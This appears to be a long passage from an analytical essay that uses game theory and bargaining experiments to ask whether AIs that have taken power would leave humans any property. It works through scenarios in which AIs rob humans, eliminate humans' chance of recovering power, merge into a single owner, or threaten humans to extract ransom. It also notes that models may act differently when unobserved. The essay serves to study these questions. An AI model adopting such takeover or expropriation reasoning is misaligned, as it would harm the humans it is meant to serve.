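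Assadi published that estimate around the start of 2026. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, which removes one reason to doubt that the feedback loop could begin. The value of r remains unsettled, because AIs could do most of the research and still find each improvement harder than the last. The limit on chips also remains. AI's growing share of the research is a reason to put the chance above Assadi's range, but it does not show how far above.

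Assadi also expected the transition to be gradual because AI abilities are uneven, citing models that could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Such examples go out of date quickly, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that different AIs will be good at different things for long enough to depend on one another.

In the interview, Assadi put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. Assadi attributed much of the risk that remained even with property rights to the possibility that a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, would rapidly outgrow the rest of the economy. Assadi accepts that property rights could not solve that problem.

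A single owner could also emerge slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AIs might build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses that come from competing. The three AIs in the running example could agree to do this without robbing one another. Their successor would own the 100, and it could take the humans' 10 without worrying about what any other AI would learn from the theft.

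## Uncertainty about who will be strong later

An AI that needs nobody today might still hold back if it expects its power to end. Humans might recover power and rule the AIs, or still stronger AIs might replace the present ones. The first possibility helps humans only if they have some chance of recovering power. The second could help them even if they stayed weak forever, but only if the stronger AIs cared how their predecessors had treated humans.

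### When the weak may return to power

*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) models two political parties that share a fixed pie in each of an endless series of periods. The party in power can divide the pie as it likes. Power follows a Markov process, so the chance of each change depends only on the parties' current strength. No court enforces a compromise. The ruling party shares because it expects the other party to do the same once in power.

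In a simplified version, the pie is 100, power changes hands with the same probability each period, and each party values the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. Each party's utility is the square root of what it receives, so it would rather have 50 every period than swing between 100 and nothing. If a ruler takes everything, sharing ends and whoever is in power takes everything from then on.

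If power changes hands 20 per cent of the time, a ruler can expect a total utility of about 61 from taking everything and about 71 from an equal split. An equal split is worthwhile as long as the chance of a change is at least 8 per cent. Below that, the ruler has reason to leave the other side a smaller share.

| Chance that power changes hands each period | Largest fixed amount, up to half, that a ruler has reason to leave |
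|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 5% | 32 |
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 |

The amount AIs share with humans falls much faster than humans' chance of returning to power. If that chance is zero, AIs will never need humans to share with them, so they gain nothing by sharing now.

The calculation also assumes that AIs prefer a steady income. An AI that valued every extra unit equally would share nothing, even with a 20 per cent chance of losing power each period. An AI in power expects to spend more of the near future in power than out of it, so it would expect to get back less than it gave up.

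In the published version of Dixit and colleagues' model, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share under the best compromises depends on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last came to power. A party may therefore keep good terms for a while after its strength has peaked. But only events since the last change of power count, so AIs in power would owe humans nothing merely because humans had once ruled. Requiring a supermajority can also lead to less compromise in the model, possibly because a party with legal protection in opposition has less to fear if cooperation breaks down.

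A small chance of returning to power could even be dangerous for humans. Rulers in the model cannot change the odds, but AIs probably could. With a 1 per cent chance of a change each period, the AIs in the example would give up about 14 of every future 100 to make a human return impossible, about five times the 2.7 they have reason to leave the humans. So they would share only if destroying whatever might let humans recover required giving up a great deal.

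### When the strong expect to become weak

AIs that have nothing to fear from humans may still fear their own successors. Assadi relied on this when he argued that useful AIs would not want a rule against useless owners, because they might become useless themselves. The precedent effect then has two parts:

precedent effect = q × λ.

Here q is the chance that an AI becomes weak while it still has property to lose, and λ (lambda) is how much its treatment of humans changes the risk that stronger AIs then rob it. Suppose stronger AIs would rob a weakened AI 30 per cent of the time if it had spared humans, and 50 per cent of the time if it had robbed them. Then λ is 0.2.

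In the running example, an AI that can spend its loot at once holds back only if the precedent effect is at least 0.1. If q is 0.5, λ must be at least 0.2. If q is 0.1, λ must be 1, which means that stronger AIs would certainly rob an AI that had robbed humans and would never rob one that had spared them. If q is below 0.1, no value of λ is enough.

The required λ rises with the delay before an AI becomes weak. If an AI expects to become weak in ten years and values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the future loss counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With q at 0.5, λ would then have to be about 0.57.

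Fast progress makes it more likely that any particular AI will fall behind. But an AI could upgrade itself, or build successors that share its goals, and it might not mind losing its property to them. A high rate of replacement therefore does not guarantee a high q.

It is harder to see why λ would be high. By the time a stronger AI decides what to do with an outdated one, the humans' fate is already settled, and the outdated AI has nothing to offer in exchange for its safety. The stronger AI needs its own reason to reward good behaviour, and it may have one if it expects to become outdated too.

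### How each generation can support the last

Economists study such chains of support with overlapping-generations games, in which each generation shares part of its life with the one before and part with the one after. Suppose each generation of AIs is strong for one period and retired for the next. A strong generation can give up a payoff of 10 to support the retired generation, which gains 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strong generation values the support it would receive in retirement at 18.

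The retired AIs cannot repay or punish anyone. They can still receive support if every generation follows the rule of supporting the retired generation unless it failed to support its own predecessors when it should have. A generation that breaks the rule saves 10 but loses support worth 18. The next generation is willing to carry out this punishment because withholding support saves it 10 and does not break the rule. Each generation therefore has a reason to follow the rule if the others do.

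This arrangement can easily fail to start, because if no generation expects support, none has a reason to give it. It also fails if the generations know which of them will be last. The last generation would give nothing because nobody would come after it, so the generation before it would give nothing either, and so on back to the first. If each generation is unsure whether another will follow, the arrangement can last only if the chance that one will is at least 10/18, or about 56 per cent.

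Suppose that supporting humans takes another 5 from each generation. Under a wider rule that covers both retired AIs and humans, a strong generation gives 15 and expects to receive support worth 18. It gains 3, so this rule can also sustain itself, as it could with any human share up to 8.

A narrower rule that covers only retired AIs works just as well and requires less from each generation. Each generation contributes 10 and expects to receive the same 18, for a net gain of 8. Retired AIs and humans are equally powerless when they need help, but every retired AI was once strong and had to decide whether to contribute. Humans never face that decision, so promising them support brings no contribution in return.

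| Rule | Cost while strong | Value of later support | Gain to each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support retired AIs | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Support retired AIs and humans | 15 | 18 | 3 |

If AIs start with the wider rule, a generation may try to drop the humans while still supporting its predecessors. It saves 5 by doing so, and loses 18 only if its successors treat this as a breach. It will therefore drop the humans if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 5/18, or about 28 per cent. The chance of punishment is λ in this game, because every generation is certain to retire and q is therefore 1. If supporting the humans took only 0.5, a chance of about 3 per cent would be enough to protect them.

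The successors have a selfish reason to punish the breach, since punishment saves them 10. But they take the same risk, because if the generation after them follows the narrower rule, it will see the punishment as a breach and withdraw its support from them. As in Assadi's argument, the wider rule may therefore last if AIs inherit it, but not if they can agree on a new one.

### Vanderschraaf's providers and recipients

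Philosophers have debated whether a similar game can defend contractarian justice. Gauthier's critics complain that contractarian theories abandon the most vulnerable people. Vanderschraaf (2011) calls this the Vulnerability Objection in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*. His later book, *Strategic Justice*, replies with a game in which self-interested people share with those who can do nothing for them.

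The game in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) matches people in pairs, with new partners in every round. One person in each pair, the provider, produces a good and offers part of it to the other, the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider decides alone. People move between the roles at random.

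Most people are inactive some of the time, so they gain from a rule that makes every provider share equally, whether or not the recipient is active. Under this rule, anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Providers then offer a guilty recipient nothing, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider.

In this model, active recipients can destroy what a provider has made, and they use this threat power to punish providers who cheated someone else. Inactive recipients have no threat power, but they benefit because active recipients are willing to punish on their behalf. The humans in the AI case would need similar defenders.

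Vanderschraaf also considers a provider who only meets inactive recipients. This person loses by following the rule in every round as a provider, but still gains from it overall if inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. An AI might accept the same bargain if it expected to be helpless that often, but would have no reason to if it never expected to be helpless.

Vanderschraaf writes that the inactive members represent the fact that everyone is vulnerable at times and that "some are vulnerable all their lives". Eriksson objects that the argument works only for temporary vulnerability. Providers gain more from universal sharing than from a rule that abandons everyone who is inactive, but they would gain still more from a rule that excluded only the permanently inactive, because the same total would be shared among fewer people. Eriksson adds that the right punishments can sustain almost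 any behaviour among self-interested people, so the model still needs an explanation of why they would choose to punish those who neglect the permanently vulnerable.

Exclusion requires people to know who is permanently vulnerable. If they could not tell, they would have to share with every inactive person or with none. Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to tell among humans, and AIs should find it even easier to tell a human from an outdated AI. Humans might be safer if the two were hard to tell apart, for example because many people had merged with AI systems, but that would protect the merged people better than ordinary humans.

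In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a model based on British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection when one of them fell ill. In the model, one randomly chosen worker is sick in each period, and anyone who refuses to contribute loses the right to receive help until they contribute again. Sugden then adds people who get sick as often as everyone else but can never contribute, and who never lose their right to receive help. If there are few enough of them, the workers still have a reason to follow the rule.

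For example, suppose a group has ten members, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the sick person. If one member can never contribute, each of the other nine gains an average of 0.7 a period from a scheme that covers everyone, and would gain 0.8 from one that excludes that member. If four can never contribute, each contributor gains 0.1 from the inclusive scheme and 0.5 from the exclusive one. With five, the inclusive scheme leaves contributors worse off than having no scheme. Contributors can therefore gain from an inclusive scheme, but they always gain more by excluding those who can never contribute.

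Sugden denies that the relationship between contributors and the permanently vulnerable is mutually advantageous. Two self-interested farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would make that agreement with someone who could never help. Sugden still thinks that a scheme of mutual help, once it existed, might grow to include such people. The rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" is close to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", and people might also find it inhumane to turn the vulnerable away. Both explanations draw on human psychology, so neither shows that AIs would extend their own scheme.

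*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that mutual-advantage theories cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that they do not guarantee protection. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first by giving an example in which the vulnerable are protected. The second matters more for a forecast about AIs, because a less burdensome rule that excludes humans is also available.

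### Not knowing who will have the veto

An experiment shows how much people's behaviour can depend on not knowing who will have power. In *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, Kagel and Wolfe (2000) asked one player to propose how to divide $15 between that player and two recipients. They then chose one recipient at random to accept or reject the offer. If that recipient rejected it, the recipient and the proposer got nothing, and the other recipient got a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session.

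Of the 460 offers, 71 per cent gave the two recipients the same amount. The most common offer was $5 for each person, and the median offer left the proposer with $7 and each recipient with $4. In an earlier experiment by Werner Güth and Eric van Damme, everyone knew in advance which recipient could reject the offer, and the other recipient received very little.

Recipients who could reject an offer did not seem to care much about the third person. They rejected 21 per cent of offers when a rejection gave the third person nothing, and 22 per cent when it gave that person $12. In a further session, where a rejection cost the third person $10, recipients rejected 14 per cent of offers, but the difference was not statistically significant once Kagel and Wolfe accounted for the size of the offers. Concern for the third person therefore explains little of the equal treatment. A better explanation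 is that either recipient might turn out to have the veto, although some proposers may also have wanted to be fair.

The rejection rates give an estimate of how large that chance has to be. Recipients accepted about 89 per cent of offers of $4 and about 19 per cent of offers below 75 cents. A proposer who offered each recipient $4 would expect to earn about $6.20. A proposer who offered one recipient $4 and the other the 10-cent minimum would keep $10.90 if the offer succeeded. If each recipient were equally likely to have the veto, the unequal offer would earn about $5.90 on average, slightly less than the equal one.

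If the neglected recipient's chance of having the veto fell below about 45 per cent, the unequal offer would pay the proposer more. This estimate assumes that people would accept or reject unequal offers at the same rates, but it suggests that equal treatment depends on a nearly equal chance of power. A proposer would have little selfish reason to be generous to a recipient with a 1 per cent chance of the veto, and none if the recipient had no chance.

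AIs that did not yet know which of them would later be strong might likewise want fair terms for the weak. But, as with Becker's insurance scheme, they would already know they were not human, so they could limit those terms to AIs.

### A stronger power that may be watching

An AI that has defeated everyone on Earth might also be unsure whether it is the strongest party now. A more powerful civilisation could be watching from elsewhere, or running the AI's world as a computer simulation. If that civilisation rewards AIs that spare humans, the AI could have a selfish reason to spare them even though the humans themselves can do nothing.

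Matolcsi (2024) gives a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and come to control much of the universe. They could then run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. If a simulated AI leaves its humans free on Earth and binds itself never to harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets to use for its own goals. If it harms them, it gets at best a computer to run on.

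An AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation. In the simplest case, sparing humans loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. Sparing them is then the better choice if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It must commit to this early, because it may later become able to tell whether its world is real. Matolcsi regards this as an offer and not a threat, since an AI that refuses is no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

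The humans who would compensate the AIs might live in a different branch of the universe from the humans who need protection. This relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Matolcsi accepts that the plan amounts to a trade between worlds. Humans in worlds where things went well give planets to AIs, and in return AIs spare the humans in worlds where things went badly.

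Soares thinks the simulations themselves add nothing to this trade. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he argues that what matters is whether the surviving humans have enough resources to make the deal worth an AI's while. Let w be the share of all these worlds in which humans win. If AIs give up one planet in every world they win, the humans must pay at least

(1 − w)/w planets

in every world where humans win. If w is 10 per cent, that is nine planets, just below Matolcsi's offer of ten. If w is one in a billion, it is about a billion planets, which would still be a tiny part of a large universe.

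Soares expects the trade to fail for three reasons. Worlds in which the same people survive may be extremely rare, because small random events may no longer change the result by the time an AI is about to take over. Worlds that separated from ours long ago may do better, but their inhabitants would have a vast number of doomed populations to save and no special reason to choose ours. AIs in other worlds might also make competing offers, such as exchanging planets with one another to get more of what each wants.

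Soares suggests, as an illustration, that the share of worlds that survive might be 2^−75, or about one in 40 billion trillion. At that share, survivors could not buy a single star for the others with everything they owned. Matolcsi thinks this is far too low, even over a few years, because illnesses, political accidents and scandals can affect how much safety research people do. He adds that if chance events made so little difference, one person's work on AI safety could not make much difference either. Soares replies that people can be very unsure which outcome is coming even if nearly all branches share it. But he agrees that over 50 years, random events could change who is born and so have a much larger effect.

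Sparing humans may also mean giving up much more than one planet. If an AI could expand faster by turning the whole Earth into a factory, sparing humans might delay it while distant galaxies moved out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would deprive the AI of at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. If w is 10 per cent, humans could compensate it with nine times that fraction of their own resources. If w is one in a billion, they would need ten times what they had. Matolcsi accepts that the trade becomes difficult at those odds.

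In another comment on the post, Lucius Bushnaq points out that AIs could run simulations too. An AI that had already won could simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored humans, and if AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this. Matolcsi answers that most of the resources would go to the reward rather than the simulation. Some humans would give several planets to save one Earth, while an AI that valued all planets equally would not give up more planets than it got back. Bushnaq still expects the humans' share to depend on their original chance of winning, however many simulations are run. He cannot say whether such a share would keep humanity alive for an hour, a year or a billion years.

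Even if the trade worked, it would protect much less than human property in general, because Matolcsi asks mainly that people be left alive and free on Earth. He also concedes that an AI racing a rival to take over might kill many people in the process, since winning first would matter more to it than the planets it would lose as a penalty. An AI might also ignore the argument or conclude that simulators with other aims were just as likely.

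The offer also depends on what the survivors will want once they are safe. Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, objects that people today cannot bind their descendants to reward the AI, so nobody knows whether they will. Matolcsi agrees that no such promise is binding, but compares it to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which a rich adult might well honour. Dai doubts that people who wanted to use every planet for their own ideals would see the reward as such a small share. The AI can expect a reward only if some survivors still care about humans in worlds they will never see.

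## Partners who care about the powerless party

An AI that cares about humans would leave them something even if it expected no reward and feared no successor. Hume thought the helpless creatures he imagined could count only on compassion. Economists represent such concern by making a party's utility depend on other parties' payoffs as well as its own. How much humans would get depends on how strongly the AIs care about them and whether that concern fades as humans become richer.

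### How the form of concern sets the share

Suppose the three AIs act as one bloc and can freely seize the humans' holding, so they control all 110. They choose h, the amount the humans end up with, and keep 110 − h.

In the simplest case, the bloc values each unit in human hands at a fixed fraction w of a unit of its own:

U = (110 − h) + w × h.

For each unit of wealth the bloc gives humans, it loses 1 and gains w, the value it places on a unit of human wealth relative to its own. If w is 0.9, every gift is a net loss, so the bloc gives humans nothing, just as an indifferent AI would. If w is 1.1, every gift is a net gain, so the bloc gives them all 110 units. With linear concern, the bloc therefore gives either everything or nothing.

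Most people care more about saving someone from starvation than about making a rich person richer. A logarithm has this property:

U = (110 − h) + a × ln(h).

The next unit for the humans is now worth a/h to the bloc, so its value falls as h rises. The bloc keeps giving until a/h falls to 1, the value to the bloc of keeping the unit, which happens when h = a. If a is 5, the humans get 5, even if the total grows to 100,000, because neither value depends on the total.

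A Cobb–Douglas function, named after the two people who made it popular in economics, gives a fixed fraction instead:

U = (110 − h)^(1 − b) × h^b.

The bloc does best when the last unit it keeps and the last unit it gives away raise U equally. That requires (1 − b)/(110 − h) = b/h, so h = 110 × b. If b is 5 per cent, the humans get 5.5 units.

| Form of concern | Humans get, if the total is 110 | Humans get, if the total is 100,000 |
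|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, w = 1.1 | 110 | 100,000 |
| Logarithmic, a = 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cobb–Douglas, b = 5% | 5.5 | 5,000 |

In all these formulas, the bloc cares about how much humans end up with, regardless of what they owned before. If humans start with 10 and the bloc's concern is logarithmic, it would take 5 from them when a = 5 and give them 5 more when a = 15.

The logarithm is also a strong assumption. Because ln(h) falls without limit as h approaches zero, an AI with any positive a will always leave the humans something. If the last term is a × ln(h + 1) instead, the first small amount given to humans is worth only a per unit to the bloc, so the bloc gives a − 1 if a is above 1 and nothing otherwise. Weak concern for humans may therefore protect a small amount for them, or none, depending on how much the AI minds humans having nothing.

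### When several AIs care

Now suppose the three AIs decide separately. They have taken the humans' 10, and each chooses how much to give back. If their gifts add up to G, each AI's utility is what it keeps plus its concern for the humans, a × ln(G), where a is 5 for the first AI, 3 for the second and 2 for the third.

The AI with a = 5 is willing to give until 5/G = 1, so the total reaches 5. Another unit for the humans would then be worth 3/5 to the second AI and 2/5 to the third. Either would have to give up 1 to provide it, so neither gives anything. The humans get all 5 from the first AI, and would still get 5 if the other two did not care about them.

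The AIs can do better by bargaining, because a gift from any one of them benefits all three. Another unit for the humans is worth 5/G + 3/G + 2/G = 10/G to the three AIs together. If the AIs can pay one another, they gain from further giving until 10/G = 1, so they agree on G = 10. With these numbers, the humans get back exactly what they had.

Suppose the disagreement point is separate giving. Doubling the humans' holding from 5 to 10 is worth a × ln 2 to each AI, or about 3.47, 2.08 and 1.39. These total 6.93, and the AIs give up 5 more to achieve the doubling, so their joint gain is 1.93. The Nash solution splits this gain equally among the three AIs. The AI that cares most contributes about 7.8 of the 10, and the others contribute about 1.4 and 0.7.

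This agreement is fragile, because the AI with a = 2 would rather stay out if the other two would go ahead without it. Those two would agree on a gift of 8. By staying out, the AI would save its 0.7, and it would value the humans' loss of 2 at only about 0.4.

Bargaining can have an even larger effect when concern is linear. Suppose each of three AIs has a third of the 110 and values a unit in human hands at 0.4 of a unit in its own. None would give anything alone. But if all three hand over everything, each values the result at 0.4 × 110 = 44, which is more than the 36⅔ it gave up. An agreement among three equally concerned AIs therefore lowers the level of concern above which they will give from 1 to one third.

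An agreement also reflects the preferences of AIs that dislike humans. Suppose a fourth AI joins the original three and loses 1 in utility for every unit the humans receive. Each unit then means a combined loss of 2 for the AIs, so they stop giving when 10/G = 2 and the humans get only 5.

Generosity can also reduce an AI's influence. Suppose two equally rich AIs both grow by 10 per cent a year, but one gives 5 per cent of its wealth to humans at the end of each year. After 50 years, the generous AI has about 8 per cent as much wealth as its rival. A single gift would weaken it much less, but if humans needed regular support, their protector could keep falling further behind.

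### Threatening humans to make someone else pay

A caring AI gives its rivals a reason to threaten humans. Suppose humans hold 5, one AI has logarithmic concern with a = 5, and a rival does not care about humans. The rival threatens to destroy all but 1 of what they hold, and would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. The caring AI would lose 5 × ln 5, or about 8, so it would be willing to pay more than the humans own to prevent this. In Nash's threat model, the ransom is half the difference between the two sides' losses, about 3.5.

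The ransom can exceed what the humans own because the caring AI, which is richer, pays it. If the rival threatens to leave the humans only 0.01, the caring AI stands to lose about 31, and the ransom rises to about 15.

An AI with logarithmic concern loses utility very steeply as the humans' share nears zero, which is why it always leaves them something and why the ransom is high. An AI with linear concern and w = 0.5 would lose only 2.5 if humans lost all 5, so its rival could extract only about 0.75. But that AI would not have given the humans anything in the first place.

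The humans keep their property if the caring AI gives in to the threat. If it refuses, or negotiations break down, the rival may carry out the threat, and the humans will suffer in a dispute that would not have happened if nobody had cared about them. As with other kinds of extortion, a firm policy of never giving in would remove the reason to threaten. But the more an AI cares about humans, the harder it may be for rivals to believe that it would stick to this policy.

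A rival could also exploit the caring AI's generosity without making threats. If the rival steals 4 of the humans' 5, the caring AI will want to replace the 4, and the rival can steal those too. The caring AI would stop giving once it expected the rival to steal the next gift.

The AI that cares about the humans would do better to defend them. Losing the 4 would reduce its utility by about 8, so it has good reason to give up as much as that to prevent the theft. If it can impose losses of more than 4 on the rival for stealing, the rival has no reason to steal. The AI's threat power would then protect humans who have none of their own, for as long as the AI remained strong enough.

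### Aversion to being ahead

An AI might also share because it dislikes inequality. The standard model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. With n parties, party i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where x is what each party receives and the sums run over all the other parties j. The number α measures how much party i minds having less than others, and β measures how much it minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no greater than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be prepared to throw money away just to reduce a lead.

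When one of two people is ahead and gives 1 to the other, the gap between them shrinks by 2. The giver loses 1 but gains 2β from greater equality, so giving is worthwhile only if β is above 1/2.

Suppose there are three people, and a proposer who is ahead of both the others gives 1 to the powerless one. The proposer's lead over that person shrinks by 2, and the lead over the other person shrinks by 1. The formula multiplies the total of 3 by β and divides by n − 1, which is 2, so the gain is 3β/2. This is more than the 1 given away only if β is above 2/3. With n parties the threshold is (n − 1)/n, so it would be 3/4 for an AI that was ahead of two other AIs and humanity.

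Fehr and Schmidt chose values of β to fit the offers people make in experiments. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have a β of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25 and 40 per cent have 0.6. The last group would share equally with one other person, but their β is still below the 2/3 needed to help a powerless third person.

An AI that is level with its rivals has even less reason to give. If one of two equal leaders gives 1 to the third party, it gains only β from narrowing the gap below it, and it loses α/2 from falling behind the other leader. Since β is less than 1, the gift is always a net loss. But if both leaders give 1, neither falls behind, and the threshold returns to 2/3. AIs that dislike inequality might therefore agree to share with humans even if none of them would do so alone.

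This model is linear, so it again rules out intermediate gifts. Someone who alone decides how much to give another person should give half if β is above 1/2 and otherwise nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, about 20 per cent of people gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half, and 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these results refute the prediction. They suggest that people's dislike of being ahead grows faster as the lead gets larger, so someone might give away part of a large lead but keep a small one.

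### What proposers give a recipient without a veto

Experiments can test whether people who bargain with each other also look after someone who has no say. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1993; journal version 1998) describes an experiment in which a proposer divided 120 points between themselves, a responder and a third person who had no decision to make. Each person had to get at least 5 points. The responder could accept or reject the division, and if they rejected it, nobody got anything.

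The experiment varied what responders could see before deciding. When responders saw the whole division, experienced proposers kept about 70 points, gave responders close to 40, and gave the powerless recipient about 10. When responders saw only their own share, they still got about a third of the points, but the powerless recipient's share fell almost to the minimum of 5.

When responders saw only the powerless recipient's share, that recipient did better and on average got more than the responder. Proposers apparently gave the powerless recipient a decent share to suggest that they had been fair to the responder too, even though they gave the responder very little.

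Among people who took part under all three conditions, responders rejected 18 of 108 proposals when they saw only the powerless recipient's share, compared with 1 when they saw the whole division and 3 when they saw only their own share. They rejected some divisions that gave the recipient very little, which suggested the proposer was greedy, and some that gave the recipient a lot, which may have looked like a false show of generosity. Experienced responders never rejected an offer purely for the recipient's sake.

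The powerless recipient therefore gained when responders, who held a veto, could judge how the proposer had treated them only by looking at the recipient's share. Assadi expects AIs to interpret the robbery of humans in a similar way. But responders needed this clue only because they could not see their own share. AIs that could check directly how their partners were treating them would need it less.

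Less experienced players were more generous. *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) reports that proposers and responders in the students' game mostly agreed on equal thirds in the early rounds. *Bargaining Outside the Lab* (Güth, Schmidt and Sutter) found the same pattern among readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit*.

The newspaper readers made a single decision, while the students played several rounds and saw the results, so student proposers could learn to use their advantage. The average amount they kept rose with experience under every information condition. The students were also Dutch undergraduates, while the newspaper readers had chosen to enter, so comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of who took part.

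The *Die Zeit* result is more encouraging for a powerless party than Kagel and Wolfe's, because readers proposed equal thirds even though they knew which recipient could not refuse. Some may still have expected responders to insist on equality for everyone.

People who pay attention to a third person's payoff are not always kind to that person. In *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková 2002), two responders could each reject a proposal. About half of the responders looked only at their own payoff. Of the rest, some rejected offers that gave the other responder too little, and some rejected offers that gave the other responder too much. Only one responder's choices fully matched any of the inequality aversion models tested.

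### Two bargainers and a third person

Schwaninger's own experiment comes closer to a negotiation among AIs, because neither bargainer had the advantage of making a final offer. At a laboratory in Vienna, 144 students played in sessions of 20 rounds. In each round, two people had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and a third person who was excluded from the bargaining. They could exchange as many offers as they liked but could not talk. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing.

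The third person received about 15 per cent on average. After the first five rounds, which Schwaninger treated as practice, the third person got nothing in 35 per cent of agreements and exactly a third in 24 per cent. When the third person got anything, the two bargainers kept equal amounts 94 per cent of the time.

Bargainers rarely offered to give up more than their partner to increase the third person's share. They did so in only 31 of the 890 counteroffers that would have increased it. The same person might therefore give the third person nothing with one partner and a full third with another. People also gave more when they decided alone than when they had to agree with someone else.

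Schwaninger explains this pattern by putting Fehr and Schmidt's utility function into the Nash solution. If the two bargainers split a total of 1 between themselves, each gets 1/2 but loses β/4 in utility from having more than the third person. If all three share equally, each bargainer gets 1/3 and loses no utility from inequality.

Suppose one bargainer has a β of 0.45 and the other has a β of 0.7. The product of their utilities is about 0.126 (0.3875 × 0.325) if they exclude the third person and about 0.111 (1/3 × 1/3) if they include that person, so they exclude the third person. If the second bargainer's β is 0.9 instead, the product from excluding the third person falls to about 0.107, and the third person gets an equal share. The model accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in what third people received.

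A bargainer who cares strongly about the third person can prevail over a more selfish partner, because a deal that excludes the third person is worth less to the caring bargainer, who therefore has less to lose if talks fail. This works only when the partner needs the caring bargainer's agreement. An AI that refused every deal unfavourable to humans might be left out if two other AIs could form a majority or carry on without it.

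People respond to one another's gifts less neatly than the AIs in the earlier calculation. Schwaninger describes an experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues in which people decided separately how much to give to someone else. About half gave the same amount regardless of what another giver did, 36 per cent gave more to make up for another giver's selfishness, and 13 per cent adjusted their gift to the other's in some other way. When the givers could communicate and their promises were binding, 75 per cent of their agreements left the givers with equal amounts.

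Bargainers in a larger exchange network are also somewhat generous to its excluded members. In *Offers beyond the negotiating dyad*, people who could give something to an excluded member gave an average of 10 per cent of the value they were bargaining over. Those who cared more about others in general gave more.

| Experiment | Conditions | Average share of the powerless recipient |
|---|---|---|
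| Güth and van Damme | Later rounds; responder sees everything | About 8% |
| Güth and van Damme | Later rounds; responder sees only own share | About 4% |
| *Offers beyond the negotiating dyad* | Exchange network | About 10% |
| Schwaninger | Two bargainers with equal power | About 15% |

### From laboratory generosity to superintelligent AIs

These results show that many people will give something to a person who can do nothing for them. They are weak evidence about superintelligent AIs, partly because the participants had so much in common with the people they helped. Fehr and Schmidt point out that people enter a laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random, so it is natural for them to compare themselves with everyone else in the game. Outside the laboratory, they may compare themselves with a smaller group, as workers in some firms do when they compare their pay only with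 their colleagues' pay. An AI might dislike inequality among AIs but leave humans out of the comparison, in which case the humans would get nothing, however large its β.

People's generosity also depends on the situation. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), van Damme writes that the three-person experiment with Güth was convincing evidence of how much context matters. Van Damme adds that people behave differently when others are watching, and suggests, following Adam Smith, that they treat others fairly partly because they want to be seen as fair. An AI with nothing to fear from anyone's opinion might lack this motive. It would also probably understand its strategic position at least as well as the experienced students, who gave the powerless recipient less than beginners did.

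The small sums in most experiments are a less serious problem than they may seem. Fehr and Schmidt cite an Indonesian study in which the amount at stake was worth three months of participants' income, and 57 per cent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 per cent of it. But recipients in that study could refuse the offer, so the result is weak evidence of how generous people are to those who cannot refuse.

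Language models can also play these games, but an equal split with a powerless recipient is weak evidence that a model cares about the recipient. Models learn from human writing, which includes discussions of these experiments, and developers train them to give answers people approve of. A model may therefore propose equal thirds because it recognises the game or because that is the expected answer. Dividing imaginary money also doesn't require it to sacrifice any goal. A better test would make generosity interfere with a goal the model was actually pursuing, when it had no reason to think anyone was watching. Even then, a more capable model with different training might behave differently.

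Small experiments also cannot distinguish between forms of concern that would have very different results in a large economy. Suppose an AI that controls 10 gives 5 to a recipient who cannot refuse. It may give away half of whatever it has, or it may have logarithmic concern with a = 5. If it later controlled 100,000, it would give 50,000 in the first case but still only 5 in the second.
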